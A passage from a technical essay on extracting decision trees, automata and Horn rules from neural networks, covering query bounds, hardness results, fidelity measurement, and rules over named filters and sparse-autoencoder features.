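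This is the promoter problem on a larger scale. The model is again a sum of many small contributions, and a short tree can include only a few of them. M-of-n tests might help, since a test such as "at least 1 of these 50 features" applies to more cases than a test of one feature. CART doesn't use them, so these results don't show how well TREPAN would do on such data. Longer descriptions can also help. Ramon and colleagues cite an earlier study of text in which it took hundreds of rules to match the model closely.

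The trees also depended heavily on the sample of cases. Ramon and colleagues drew ten random resamples of each training set, extracted a tree from each, and compared the features used by each pair of trees. The average share of a pair's features that appeared in both trees ranged from 6% on the smaller MovieLens dataset to 38% on Flickr. When there are thousands of features, many can serve almost equally well in a tree.

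### Trees from language models

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* tests much larger networks on much simpler inputs. Its experiments use two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that can fill in a missing word and have more than 100 million parameters. Each query is a sentence such as "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the model's answer is whichever of "she" and "he" it assigns a higher probability.

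Each sentence combined one of 5 birth periods, one of 9 locations and one of 8 occupations, which gives 22 Boolean features but only 5 · 9 · 8 = 360 possible sentences. TREPAC learned trees with 3 to 18 tests from samples of 124 to 546 sentences. Labelling a sample took about 85 to 510 seconds. The trees showed that the models rely mainly on occupation. The most frequent extracted rule was that a nurse is "she".

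On average, the trees disagreed with the models on less than 20% of the sentences used to build them. The paper doesn't report fidelity on separate test sentences or a baseline. Sampling wasn't really necessary, since six of the 16 sample sizes exceed 360. In those cases, querying every possible sentence once would have taken fewer queries and allowed an exact measurement of fidelity. The experiment shows that queries work on a network of this size, but it provides little evidence about how well they work on high-dimensional inputs.

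The theory behind TREPAC is more informative about scale. Suppose a tree agrees with the network on every sampled input. The standard bound for this case says that, with probability 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of all inputs from the same distribution if the number of samples is at least

ln(H / δ) / ε

where H is the number of trees that the algorithm could have returned. There are at most

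C · F^n · 2^(n+1)

trees with n tests on F Boolean features, where C is the number of possible tree shapes. (The paper instead uses n^F, which makes the required number of queries grow in proportion to the number of features.)

With 15 single-feature tests and the paper's values of 0.2 for ε and 0.1 for δ, the bound is about 380 queries for 22 features and about 960 for a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels. Reducing the permitted disagreement from 20% to 5% multiplies both numbers by four, but the bound is still surprisingly low for an input as wide as the image.

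The bound applies only if the algorithm finds a tree of that size matching the network on all the samples. On the promoter networks, TREPAN could use up to 630,000 queries and 31 tests, and its trees still disagreed with the networks on 10.9% of the test cases.

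## What queries cannot remove

Suppose a network with 100 Boolean features outputs "false" except when 20 particular features all have particular values. A uniformly drawn input meets all 20 conditions with probability 1/2^20, or about once in a million draws. The chance that N draws include at least one such input is

1 − (1 − 1/2^20)^N

and it takes about 3.1 million draws to bring this to 95%. An extraction in Craven's thesis could use at most about 630,000 queries. With that many uniform draws, the chance of seeing the exception even once is 45%. Each extra condition doubles the number of draws, so an exception with 30 conditions takes about 3.2 billion.

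Choosing inputs more carefully helps only if the network's other answers hint at where the exception is. Here they don't, because each "false" eliminates just one setting of the 20 features. Someone who knew which 20 features mattered and never repeated a setting would still need about 996,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding the exception. Using realistic inputs finds it sooner if real cases often meet its conditions, but may never find it otherwise.

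### What a fidelity estimate guarantees

A tree with a single "false" leaf matches this network on 99.9999% of uniform inputs. It would almost always get a perfect score on a fidelity test, and that score would be nearly correct. The tree is inadequate only for readers who need to know whether the network ever outputs anything other than "false".

Suppose a tree matches the network on all N test inputs, none of which were used to build it. Then, with 95% confidence, the two disagree on at most 3/N of inputs from the same source, or 0.03% for 10,000 test inputs. As with TREPAN's purity test, this bound doesn't depend on the number of features. But 0.03% of the possible settings of 100 Boolean features is still about 4 × 10^26 inputs.

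The estimate also doesn't show where the disagreements are. If one patient in 3,500 has a rare disease, a tree could be wrong about every one of them and still match the network on more than 99.97% of patients. Exact verification can rule out exceptions in a region, but it takes much more computation, as described earlier.

### What PAC learning promises

The previous section gave a bound of about 960 queries for a 15-test tree on a large black-and-white image, provided the algorithm finds a tree that matches all the answers. Learning theorists also study how much computation it takes to find such a tree.

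In the PAC model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives inputs drawn at random from a distribution D, each labeled by an unknown function f. f belongs to a known class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The error of the learner's output h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) when x is drawn from D. An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every f in the class, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting an h with error at most ε. The algorithm is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the number of features, the size of f, 1/ε and 1/δ.

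Craven applies this model to extraction by letting f be the function the network computes, so fidelity is 1 minus the error. He found no result that guarantees efficient extraction of small trees from arbitrary networks, but two partial results come close.

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler showed in 1989 that trees of a fixed rank are efficiently learnable when all features are Boolean. A leaf has rank 0. If the two branches of a test have the same rank r, the tree has rank r + 1, and otherwise it has the larger of the two ranks. A long chain of tests where at least one branch of every test is a leaf has rank 1, while a complete tree with four levels of tests has rank 4.

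The algorithm's running time is exponential in the tree's rank. A tree with s leaves has a rank of at most log₂ s, so for trees in general the time grows as n^O(log s), where n is the number of features. A tree with 15 tests has 16 leaves and a rank of at most 4. Ignoring constants, the time bound for that tree is n^4, which is 10^8 for 100 features and 6 × 10^18 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

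The tree this algorithm returns can also be much larger than necessary. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, note that its size can reach n^Ω(log s), so it can grow about as fast as the running time. The algorithm can therefore meet its fidelity guarantee with a tree too large for anyone to read.

Bshouty's 1993 algorithm learns Boolean decision trees of any rank in polynomial time, using both membership and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete description and asks whether it matches the target on every input. If it doesn't, the learner receives a counterexample, an input on which the two differ.

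But Bshouty's algorithm outputs a circuit rather than a tree. The circuit has three layers of "and" and "or", for example an "and" of several "or"s, each of which combines several "and"s. Craven thinks such circuits may be reasonably comprehensible, though that surely depends on their size. The running time is polynomial in the size of the smallest tree that represents the network exactly, but that tree may be very large.

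### Small trees are hard to find, even with queries

A 2023 paper by Koch and colleagues gives strong evidence that queries do not also make it easy to find a small tree. Their theorem concerns functions of n Boolean features that some tree with s single-feature tests computes exactly, where s grows at most linearly with n. Suppose an algorithm can query such a function and draw random labelled examples from a distribution D. If it always runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, outputs a tree of at most s tests whose error under D is below a small constant (which they later put at 1%), then a randomised algorithm could solve SAT in polynomial time. SAT is the general form of the logic puzzle in the Reluplex proof, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm for it exists.

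The proof starts from a graph, a set of points with edges joining some pairs. The function has one feature per point and is "true" when exactly two features are true and an edge joins their points. In a tree for this function, the input with no true features follows the path on which every tested feature is false, and its class is "false". If that path tested neither end of some edge, the input in which only those two ends are true would reach the same leaf, although its class is "true". So the path has to test at least one end of every edge.

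A set of points with this property is a vertex cover, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The smallest cover has one point if 99 points all connect to a central one, and 50 if 100 points form a ring. Koch and colleagues modify the function so that the size of the whole tree reflects the size of the cover. They also construct a distribution under which a tree that is too small makes too many errors.

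Queries don't help because the learner could already work out their answers from the graph. The theorem holds even if the learner is given the distribution and the full function, written as a decision tree, so the difficulty is entirely computational. Older proofs for random examples don't extend to queries because they built the solution to a hard problem into the function, where a few well-chosen queries would reveal it.

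Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, strengthened the result by showing that the task remains NP-hard even if the learner may return a tree larger than the smallest one by any constant factor, such as 2 or 100, although the permitted error depends on the factor. They combine r copies of a hard function into one that is true when an odd number of the copies are true. If a 1% difference in tree size is hard to detect for one copy, a factor of 1.01^r is hard to detect for r copies. Under a stronger assumption about SAT, the factor can grow with the size of the tree.

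These theorems have limits that matter for extraction:

- They concern the worst function and the worst distribution. Under the uniform distribution, an algorithm that Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan published in 2022 uses queries to learn trees in almost polynomial time.
- They describe growth, so they don't apply to a fixed limit such as 15 tests. One could in principle try every tree of that size, but for 100 features there are up to 6 × 10^41.
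- They don't rule out a fast algorithm that uses queries and returns a tree of unrestricted size. Koch and colleagues conjecture that none can beat n^O(log s), but nobody has proved it.

*Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn decision trees from random examples alone, even if its output can be any size and only has to be slightly better than guessing. The assumption, W[1] ≠ FPT, is that certain search problems remain hard even when the solution is small. The proof doesn't apply to learners that can make queries, so an extraction method that only relabels existing data faces a limit that a method with queries may avoid.

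### The best tree of a limited size

The results so far assume that some tree of reasonable size matches the network on every input. Someone extracting a tree usually has no reason to believe this. They want the best tree that is small enough to read, even if it sometimes disagrees with the network.

Agnostic PAC learning describes this goal more closely. It drops the assumption that the target belongs to a known class. The learner chooses its output from a class of descriptions, such as all trees with at most five tests. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of its output is at most ε above the lowest error in that class. Craven argues that this is the right measure of success for extraction, because it lets the user put readability first and then ask for as much fidelity as possible.

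Even when no perfect tree exists, a network can easily answer the number of queries needed. For H possible trees, a standard bound on that number is 2·ln(2H/δ)/ε². For 15-test trees on the image of 224 by 224 pixels, with ε at 5% and δ at 10%, the bound is about 154,000 queries, 40 times as many as when a perfect tree exists.

The computation is much harder. Auer, Holte and Maass published an agnostic learner called T2 in 1995 that finds the best tree with two levels of tests. Extended to d levels, with n features and m examples, its running time grows as

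n^d · m^(d−1) · log m

Each extra level multiplies the time by n·m. For 100 features and 1,000 examples, at a billion operations per second and ignoring constant factors, the times are:

| Levels of tests | Most tests in the tree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 2.8 hours |
| 4 | 15 | 32 years |

Two-level decision trees are often too shallow. In a comparison on 15 problems that Craven cites, T2 was more accurate than C4.5 on five and much less accurate on several others. T2 met its guarantee even on the problems where it did worse, because the guarantee compares its tree only with other two-level trees. If the best two-level tree matches a network half the time, as it does for parity, then a tree that matches the network half the time meets the guarantee.

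TREPAN avoids this by choosing one test at a time, but it gives up the guarantee. A 1996 result by Kearns and Mansour helps explain why this often works anyway. They showed that slightly modified versions of C4.5 and CART can reach any accuracy if, for every distribution over the inputs, some available test predicts the class a little better than guessing. But the result puts no useful limit on the size of the tree, and parity violates its condition for single-feature tests. Craven left open which assumptions would guarantee that TREPAN is efficient.

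### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

Equivalence queries would make the 20-condition exception easy to find. The learner proposes "always false" and receives a counterexample, an input that meets all 20 conditions. It then changes the 100 features one at a time, querying the network after each change. The answer switches to "false" for exactly the 20 features that matter. A second equivalence query confirms the resulting rule. The extraction takes two equivalence queries and 100 membership queries, while random sampling takes about 3.1 million draws to see the exception once.

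A network can't answer equivalence queries, because it only classifies the inputs it receives. The usual substitute, which goes back to Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s, is a random test. The learner draws a batch of inputs and checks whether its description classifies each one as the network does. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and if there is none, the learner stops.

To limit the error to ε with a risk of δ, a single test needs ln(1/δ)/ε inputs. With ε at 0.1% and δ at 5%, that is about 3,000. A learner that may go through ten rounds can divide the risk equally between them, which raises the number to about 5,300 per round. With this substitute, Bshouty's algorithm becomes a PAC learner. (Craven writes that membership queries alone are then enough, but the learner also needs random inputs from the distribution on which its error will be measured.)

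The substitution brings back the original problem. For the network with the hidden exception, a test with 3,000 uniform inputs would accept "always false" 99.7% of the time. The 100 membership queries that find the conditions are useless without a first counterexample.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better source of counterexamples for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the state, after each symbol. They extracted finite automata, which also read one symbol at a time but have a limited number of states. For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a word contains an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1.

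Their learner is Angluin's L* algorithm from 1987. L* treats two prefixes as leading to the same state until it finds a suffix that, added to both, gives one word the network accepts and one it rejects. It uses membership queries to check whether the network accepts a word. When L* has a complete automaton, it makes an equivalence query.

To answer that query, Weiss and colleagues build a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's possible states into groups, starting with a single group. They explore both automata in parallel, starting with the shortest words. When the automata conflict, the researchers run the network on the words in question. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, so they split a group and start again. Every counterexample is genuine, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches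 the network. The method also has to read the network's internal state, so only its membership queries are black-box.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained networks on random languages that need ten states and three symbols. With 500 hidden values per layer, all three extractions hit the 30-second limit, but the extracted automata had only ten states and agreed with the networks on at least 99.9% of random test words. An older method, which divides the range of each state value in the network into two intervals, didn't finish in 1,000 seconds and often produced over 60,000 states.

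They compared the two sources of counterexamples on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

| | Agreement with the network on its training words | Deepest nesting the automaton handles |
|---|---|---|
| First network, grouped states | 99.98% | 8 |
| First network, random words | 87.12% | 2 |
| Second network, grouped states | 99.98% | 8 |
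| Second network, random words | 94.19% | 3 |

Random words fail here for the same reason that random inputs failed with the 20-condition exception. The shortest word with three nested pairs is "((()))", and a random six-symbol word from this alphabet has a 1 in 482 million chance of being that word. On the first network, random testing found two counterexamples, while the grouped states led to ten, each within 11 seconds. One of them was an unbalanced word that the network wrongly accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training words.

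Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no such mistake in 400 seconds. But the method failed to extract an accurate automaton. After 178 seconds, L* proposed one with 134 states whose accuracy on the training words was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network learned. The counterexamples the method finds are still useful for identifying the network's mistakes.

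### Horn rules

A similar approach works for rules of a restricted form. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, Persia and Ozaki (2022) treat the network as a teacher and use an algorithm by Angluin to learn Horn rules from it. A Horn rule, such as "if x5, then x2", applies when all the features in its condition are true, and it has at most one feature as its conclusion. Their queries can leave the values of some features unspecified, much as a patient's record may lack some test results.

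Ozaki's group later dealt with the more basic problem that Horn rules can't describe most networks exactly. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) extracts the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that hold for every input in the "true" class. These rules give necessary conditions for an input to be "true", unlike the conjunctive rules in earlier sections, which give sufficient ones.

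For the five-feature perceptron, the envelope consists of three rules:

- x1 is true
- if x5, then x2
- if x5, then x3

Ten inputs obey all three rules, but the perceptron outputs "true" for only eight of them. In the other two, x1 is true, x2, x3 and x5 are false, and x4 can be either. No Horn rules can exclude these two while admitting the eight, because if two inputs obey a set of Horn rules, so does the input whose true features are those the two share. The perceptron outputs "true" when only x1 and x2 are true and when only x1 and x3 are true, so any Horn rules that admit both inputs must also admit the one in which only x1 is true. The envelope matches the perceptron on 30 of the 32 possible inputs, a fidelity of 93.75%.

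On such a network, Angluin's original algorithm may never stop, because it can keep receiving the same counterexample. Blum and colleagues changed it to recognise inputs that no Horn rule can exclude and to exclude each one with a separate rule of another form. With V features, E rules in the envelope and k inputs of this kind, their proof limits the algorithm to

- (2V + 1) · (E + k) equivalence queries
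- (V + 1) · (E + k)² membership queries

If 20 Horn rules over 100 features describe a network exactly, k is 0 and these limits are 4,020 and 40,400. But k can be exponential in the number of features. For the 11-of-21 unit, no Horn rule holds for all the "true" inputs, so the envelope is empty and k is 1,048,576. Blum and colleagues also prove that extracting envelopes in polynomial time is as hard as learning arbitrary formulas made of "or" clauses joined by "and", which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

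The method was applied to language models based on BERT, using sentences much like those in the TREPAC experiment. Batches of random sentences replaced equivalence queries. The extracted rules linked occupations to genders in ways that agreed with earlier studies of bias in these models. This agreement makes the rules plausible, but it doesn't measure how completely they describe the models.

### Finding, certifying and shortening a description

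These results involve three different obstacles to extraction. A good description may be hard to find, it may be hard to certify, or no short one may exist. Each can occur without the others:

| Function | Short exact description? | Hard to find? | Hard to certify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges of a graph, as a decision tree | yes, for suitable graphs | yes | no |
| Logic puzzle without a solution | yes, "always false" | no | yes |
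| 11-of-21 unit, in conjunctive rules | no | no | no |

In the first row, certifying a tree is easy when the function is also available as a tree, because one can compare every pair of leaves, one from each tree, that the same input can reach. In the last row, finding the rules takes no search, because every choice of 11 features gives a rule.

Queries help most with finding a description. The learner can get as many labels as it wants and change one feature at a time, which is how 100 queries can isolate 20 conditions. Bshouty's algorithm and the almost polynomial algorithm for uniform inputs both depend on queries. Even with queries, finding the smallest tree, or one within a constant factor of its size, is NP-hard in the worst case.

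Membership queries can give only statistical evidence that the extracted rules agree with the network, because proving it with queries would require testing every input. An exact verifier can sometimes prove agreement, but it needs access to the weights.

Queries can't shorten a description that has to be long, and a faithful tree for the promoter networks may have to be long. A shorter description would require either lower fidelity or a different form of rule.

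## Writing rules over fewer, larger features

A description can also be shorter if its conditions refer to features larger than one input value. The image classifier VGG16 takes about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. A rule over them might begin "if the red value of pixel 20,417 is below 0.3". Even if a verifier had proved this rule valid, a reader could not tell what kind of photograph it covers. Shifting the photograph by a few pixels would change whether many such conditions hold, even though the photograph would look almost the same to a person. Text has the same problem, because inserting a word at the start of a sentence moves every later word to a new position.

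The alternative is to first map each input to a small set of features, such as whether a photograph shows grass, and then extract rules over those features.

### Removing inputs

The simplest mapping keeps some inputs and drops the rest. This causes errors in the rules only if the dropped inputs still affect the network's output. Pruning had left the exchange-rate network with connections from only 20 of its 69 features, so leaving the other 49 out of the rules caused no errors.

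Feature selection suits tables, where a single column such as blood pressure means something. With images, keeping 200 of the 150,000 pixel values shortens the rules, but they still describe pixels. Selection is more useful later in the network, where the features are larger. A convolutional layer has sets of shared weights called filters, and each filter's activations are high wherever its pattern occurs in the image.

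In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) trained VGG16 networks on chest X-rays and switched off random filters in the last convolutional layer. The networks stayed about as accurate with up to 60 to 70% of these filters off. This suggests that rules may need only a fraction of the filters, although a network can keep its accuracy and still classify some images differently.

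### Turning filters into conditions

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, extract rules over filters in five steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and add up the sizes of each filter's activations across each image.
2. Count a filter as true for an image if this total exceeds the filter's average over the training images, and as false otherwise.
3. Learn a decision tree that predicts the network's class from these truth values.
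4. Turn each path into a rule, and merge pairs of rules that differ only in whether one filter is true or false.
5. Look at the ten training images that activate each remaining filter most, and give the filter a name.

ERIC was tested on VGG16 networks that each distinguish three of five road scenes, which gives ten combinations. In the best case (desert roads, forest roads and streets), ERIC extracted 25 rules with 127 conditions in total, using 33 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer. These rules classified 90.3% of test images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the network. Over all ten combinations, the rules were on average 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks.

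Townsend and colleagues show fidelity only in graphs, but the accuracies of the rules and the network limit its possible range, as they did for C4.5's trees and Craven's networks. In the best case, fidelity lies between 85.0% and 95.6%. For driveways, forest roads and streets, it is at most 78.7%, because the rules reached 69.6% accuracy and the network 90.9%. For desert roads, forest roads and highways, the accuracies are almost equal, at 81.4% and 81.5%, but fidelity could still be anywhere from 62.9% to 99.9%.

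One extracted rule is "if crowd and not grass, then street". The rules describe only how the last layer's filters determine the class, not how the network computes those filters. When Townsend and colleagues also extracted rules for earlier layers, accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially with the number of layers.

In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) replaced ERIC's tree with a learner that produces general rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". They also tried first retraining the network with Elite BackProp, which makes only a few filters respond strongly to each class. Each cell below gives fidelity, the number of filters in the rules, and the number of conditions.

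| Task | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 89%, 11, 52 | 93%, 16, 28 | 93%, 8, 12 |
| 5 kinds of room | 65%, 57, 171 | 67%, 56, 131 | 70%, 12, 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 39%, 85, 208 | 46%, 84, 131 | 49%, 36, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 73%, 232, 626 | 75%, 206, 418 | 85%, 58, 99 |

Padalkar and colleagues took ERIC's figures from earlier papers, so the methods were applied to different networks. Retraining shortened the rules most, but it fails Craven's generality criterion.

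Fidelity fell sharply as the number of room types grew. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the true-or-false step, which loses more information when more filters matter. The number of classes can't be the only cause, since fidelity was much higher for 43 types of traffic sign than for ten types of room. They suggest that signs have clearer edges, which makes it easier for filters to learn good patterns. The network itself classified 98% of the sign images correctly, but only 70% of the room images when there were ten types.

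### Giving the features names

A rule over filters is no easier to read than a rule over pixels until someone works out what each filter responds to. Townsend and colleagues named 11 filters by hand. Some were easy to name, such as one that responded to crowds. The one they called "TreesMisc" was harder, because it responded to images with cars, a lake or wooden planks in the centre.

Another approach is to choose the concepts first. Padalkar and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Ferreira and colleagues that trains additional networks to detect human-defined concepts from the main network's activations. The rules then use only those concepts, but someone has to supply a network to detect them.

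Padalkar and colleagues instead name existing filters automatically, using photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. For each filter in the rules, they take the ten photographs that activate it most and measure which objects fill the regions where it is active. The filter is named after the highest-scoring object and any others within a chosen margin of the top score. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets door".

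They then checked the names by eye on test images that the rules had classified correctly. A name counted as right if at least one of its objects was visible where the filter was active. Wider margins raised the score, but partly because longer names are easier to satisfy. The check covered only filters that were on. In a rule such as "if bathtub and not bed, then bathroom", the second condition holds whenever the "bed" filter is off, and nobody checked whether such images contain no bed.

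Lists of concepts work less well in specialised fields. Ngan and colleagues argue that in radiology it may be impossible to say in advance which concepts matter. They ran ERIC on their X-ray networks and grouped the filters by the part of the chest where they were most active, which works because the lungs are in roughly the same place in every image. The rules for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) had at most three conditions each and a fidelity of 97.9%. The rules for COVID-19 had a fidelity of 99.7%. Each task had only two classes, and they had trained the networks with Elite BackProp, so these figures don't show that ERIC would do as well on ordinary networks with many classes.

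In the pleural-effusion networks, 66% of the filters had no clear anatomical region, but switching them all off still noticeably reduced accuracy. A description limited to features people can name would therefore leave out part of what the network uses.

### Features learned from transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, usually lack units that each detect one concept. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) add a layer of units that are either on or off and learn to respond to visual concepts. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a penalty keeps most of these units off, and NeSyFOLD's learner then extracts the rules. This approach requires modifying the network.

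A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list, without changing the original network. Researchers usually interpret each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead describe features with rules extracted from the language model GPT-2 small.

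Their rules describe attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a head computes a weighted sum of information from that token and the earlier ones. Under a typical rule, an output feature is active if "If" occurs earlier and the current token is "then". Two scores, both calculated from the network's weights, show which pairs of features matter. The value score measures how much a feature of the earlier token raises the output feature, and the attention score measures how much weight the current token's features give to that earlier token.

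The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of input features. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They rank these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much each pair affects the output feature on sample text. The rules predict that the output feature is active if any of the selected pairs occurs.

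Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 such rules describe most features well, though features in higher layers need more rules, and the rules still match them less closely. They tested 100 features per head and plotted precision, recall and F1. Half the test passages activated the feature strongly and half didn't activate it at all, so always predicting "active" would give an F1 score of 0.67. They acknowledge that this test favours recall over precision, because it rarely includes passages that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature.

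The rules also showed that some tokens suppress a feature, which is easy to miss when reading only the passages where the feature is most active. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, when the current token is "com" and "://" occurs earlier. If "twitter" also occurs, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Rules that require a token to be absent were common even in the first layer, found for over a fourth of the features according to the paper's abstract and over a third according to its introduction. Some other features depend on how often a word occurs.

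A full description would be enormous. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the autoencoder for each head's output has 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, that comes to about 29 million rules for one small model from 2019, not counting its other layers. Each rule also describes only when one feature is active, not which word the model predicts next.

In the first layer, the conditions are easy to read because they correspond to tokens. In later layers, they refer to features that have to be named, and the names can be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that is most active on passages that look like step-by-step reasoning. But the feature responds to technical vocabulary, and is just as active on descriptions of artwork that use the same words.

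Recent work offers ways to test a feature's name. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present a tool that lets users type their own text and see whether it activates a feature. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a language model writes a short rule for a set of tokens, such as "starts with b". In a separate query, the model receives only the rule and must pick out new tokens that belong to the set. A vague or mistaken rule should lead to a low score.

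Short rules can still add up to a long explanation. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data in which each autoencoder feature has a rule, with an average of 2.4 conditions per rule. On one dataset, 19 of the 57 features are active in a typical decision. If their rules are of average length, a user would have to read about 46 conditions to understand one prediction.

### How the two errors combine

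Researchers measure the fidelity of ERIC's rules using truth values from the network's own filters. A person who reads "if crowd and not grass, then street" has only the photograph to judge by. The rule can then fail either because it does not match the network even with the filters' values, or because those values do not match what the person sees.

Suppose this is the only rule, and any photograph that doesn't satisfy it counts as "not street". Crowds and grass each appear in half of the photographs, independently of each other. Each filter is wrong about its object in 10% of photographs, also independently. The table shows how often these mistakes change the rule's answer.

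| In the photograph | Correct answer under the rule | Chance that the filters give the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| crowd, no grass | street | 19% |
| crowd and grass | not street | 9% |
| neither | not street | 9% |
| grass, no crowd | not street | 1% |

The four cases are equally common, so the filters change the answer on 9.5% of photographs. Now suppose that the rule, using the filters' values, disagrees with the network on 5%. With two classes, the person's answer differs from the network's when exactly one of the two errors occurs. If the errors are independent, that happens on

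0.05 · 0.905 + 0.95 · 0.095 = 13.6%

of photographs. The reported fidelity would be 95%, but someone applying the rule by eye would match the network on only about 86%. If the two errors never fell on the same photograph, this figure would be 85.5%. If they overlapped as much as possible, they would partly cancel and it would be 95.5%.

Filter errors affect longer rules more. If a photograph satisfies all five conditions of a rule and each filter is independently wrong 10% of the time, all five filters are right only 59% of the time.

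Even if the names are perfect, the mapping limits fidelity because it discards information. If a filter's average is 40, totals of 41 and 90 both count as true. Suppose 10% of images have the same truth values for every filter, and the network puts 70% of these in one class and 30% in another. Any set of rules over these features, however long, must then disagree with the network on at least 3% of all images.

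The mapping also makes access to the network necessary again. ERIC and the method used to extract rules from GPT-2 read activations, while Elite BackProp and the added layer for image transformers require changes to the network. A separate program that detects crowds and grass wouldn't need this access. But the rules would then show only how the network's answers vary with those objects, and the network might be using something the program doesn't detect.

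Generating queries becomes harder too. TREPAN can generate a complete input that satisfies the tests on a path, but conditions like "crowd and not grass" don't determine the pixels of a photograph. ERIC and NeSyFOLD learn only from existing images, so they can run short of examples for their more specific rules, as C4.5 does.

### What a reader may gain

Lower fidelity may be acceptable if it yields rules that people can use. A network trained only to distinguish streets from forest and desert roads may well learn "if crowd and not grass, then street", even though that is a poor definition of a street. Knowing the rule can also help people find the network's mistakes. Townsend and colleagues show a forest scene with people and no grass, which both the rules and the network classify as a street.

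The X-ray study provides a stronger example, in which one of the COVID-19 rules included a filter from the group without a clear anatomical region. Ngan and colleagues compared the images that activated this filter most and least, and found that it responded to how grey the image was, which is not a medical reason for a diagnosis. Greyness may have helped to identify COVID-19 images because they came from a different collection than the healthy ones. The network's accuracy of 98.6% did not reveal this problem. A faithful rule over pixels would also depend on greyness, but a reader would have to notice it among thousands of conditions.

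There is much less evidence about how well other readers understand such rules. Padalkar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lage and colleagues in which people found rule sets harder to interpret as they grew larger. That study supports shorter descriptions but doesn't test whether named features help. In the ERIC, NeSyFOLD and GPT-2 studies, the researchers interpreted the features or checked the names themselves, and Ngan and colleagues leave work with clinicians to future research. Researchers could test understanding directly by giving one group of people rules over named features and another group more faithful rules over raw inputs, then asking both to predict the network's outputs on new cases.
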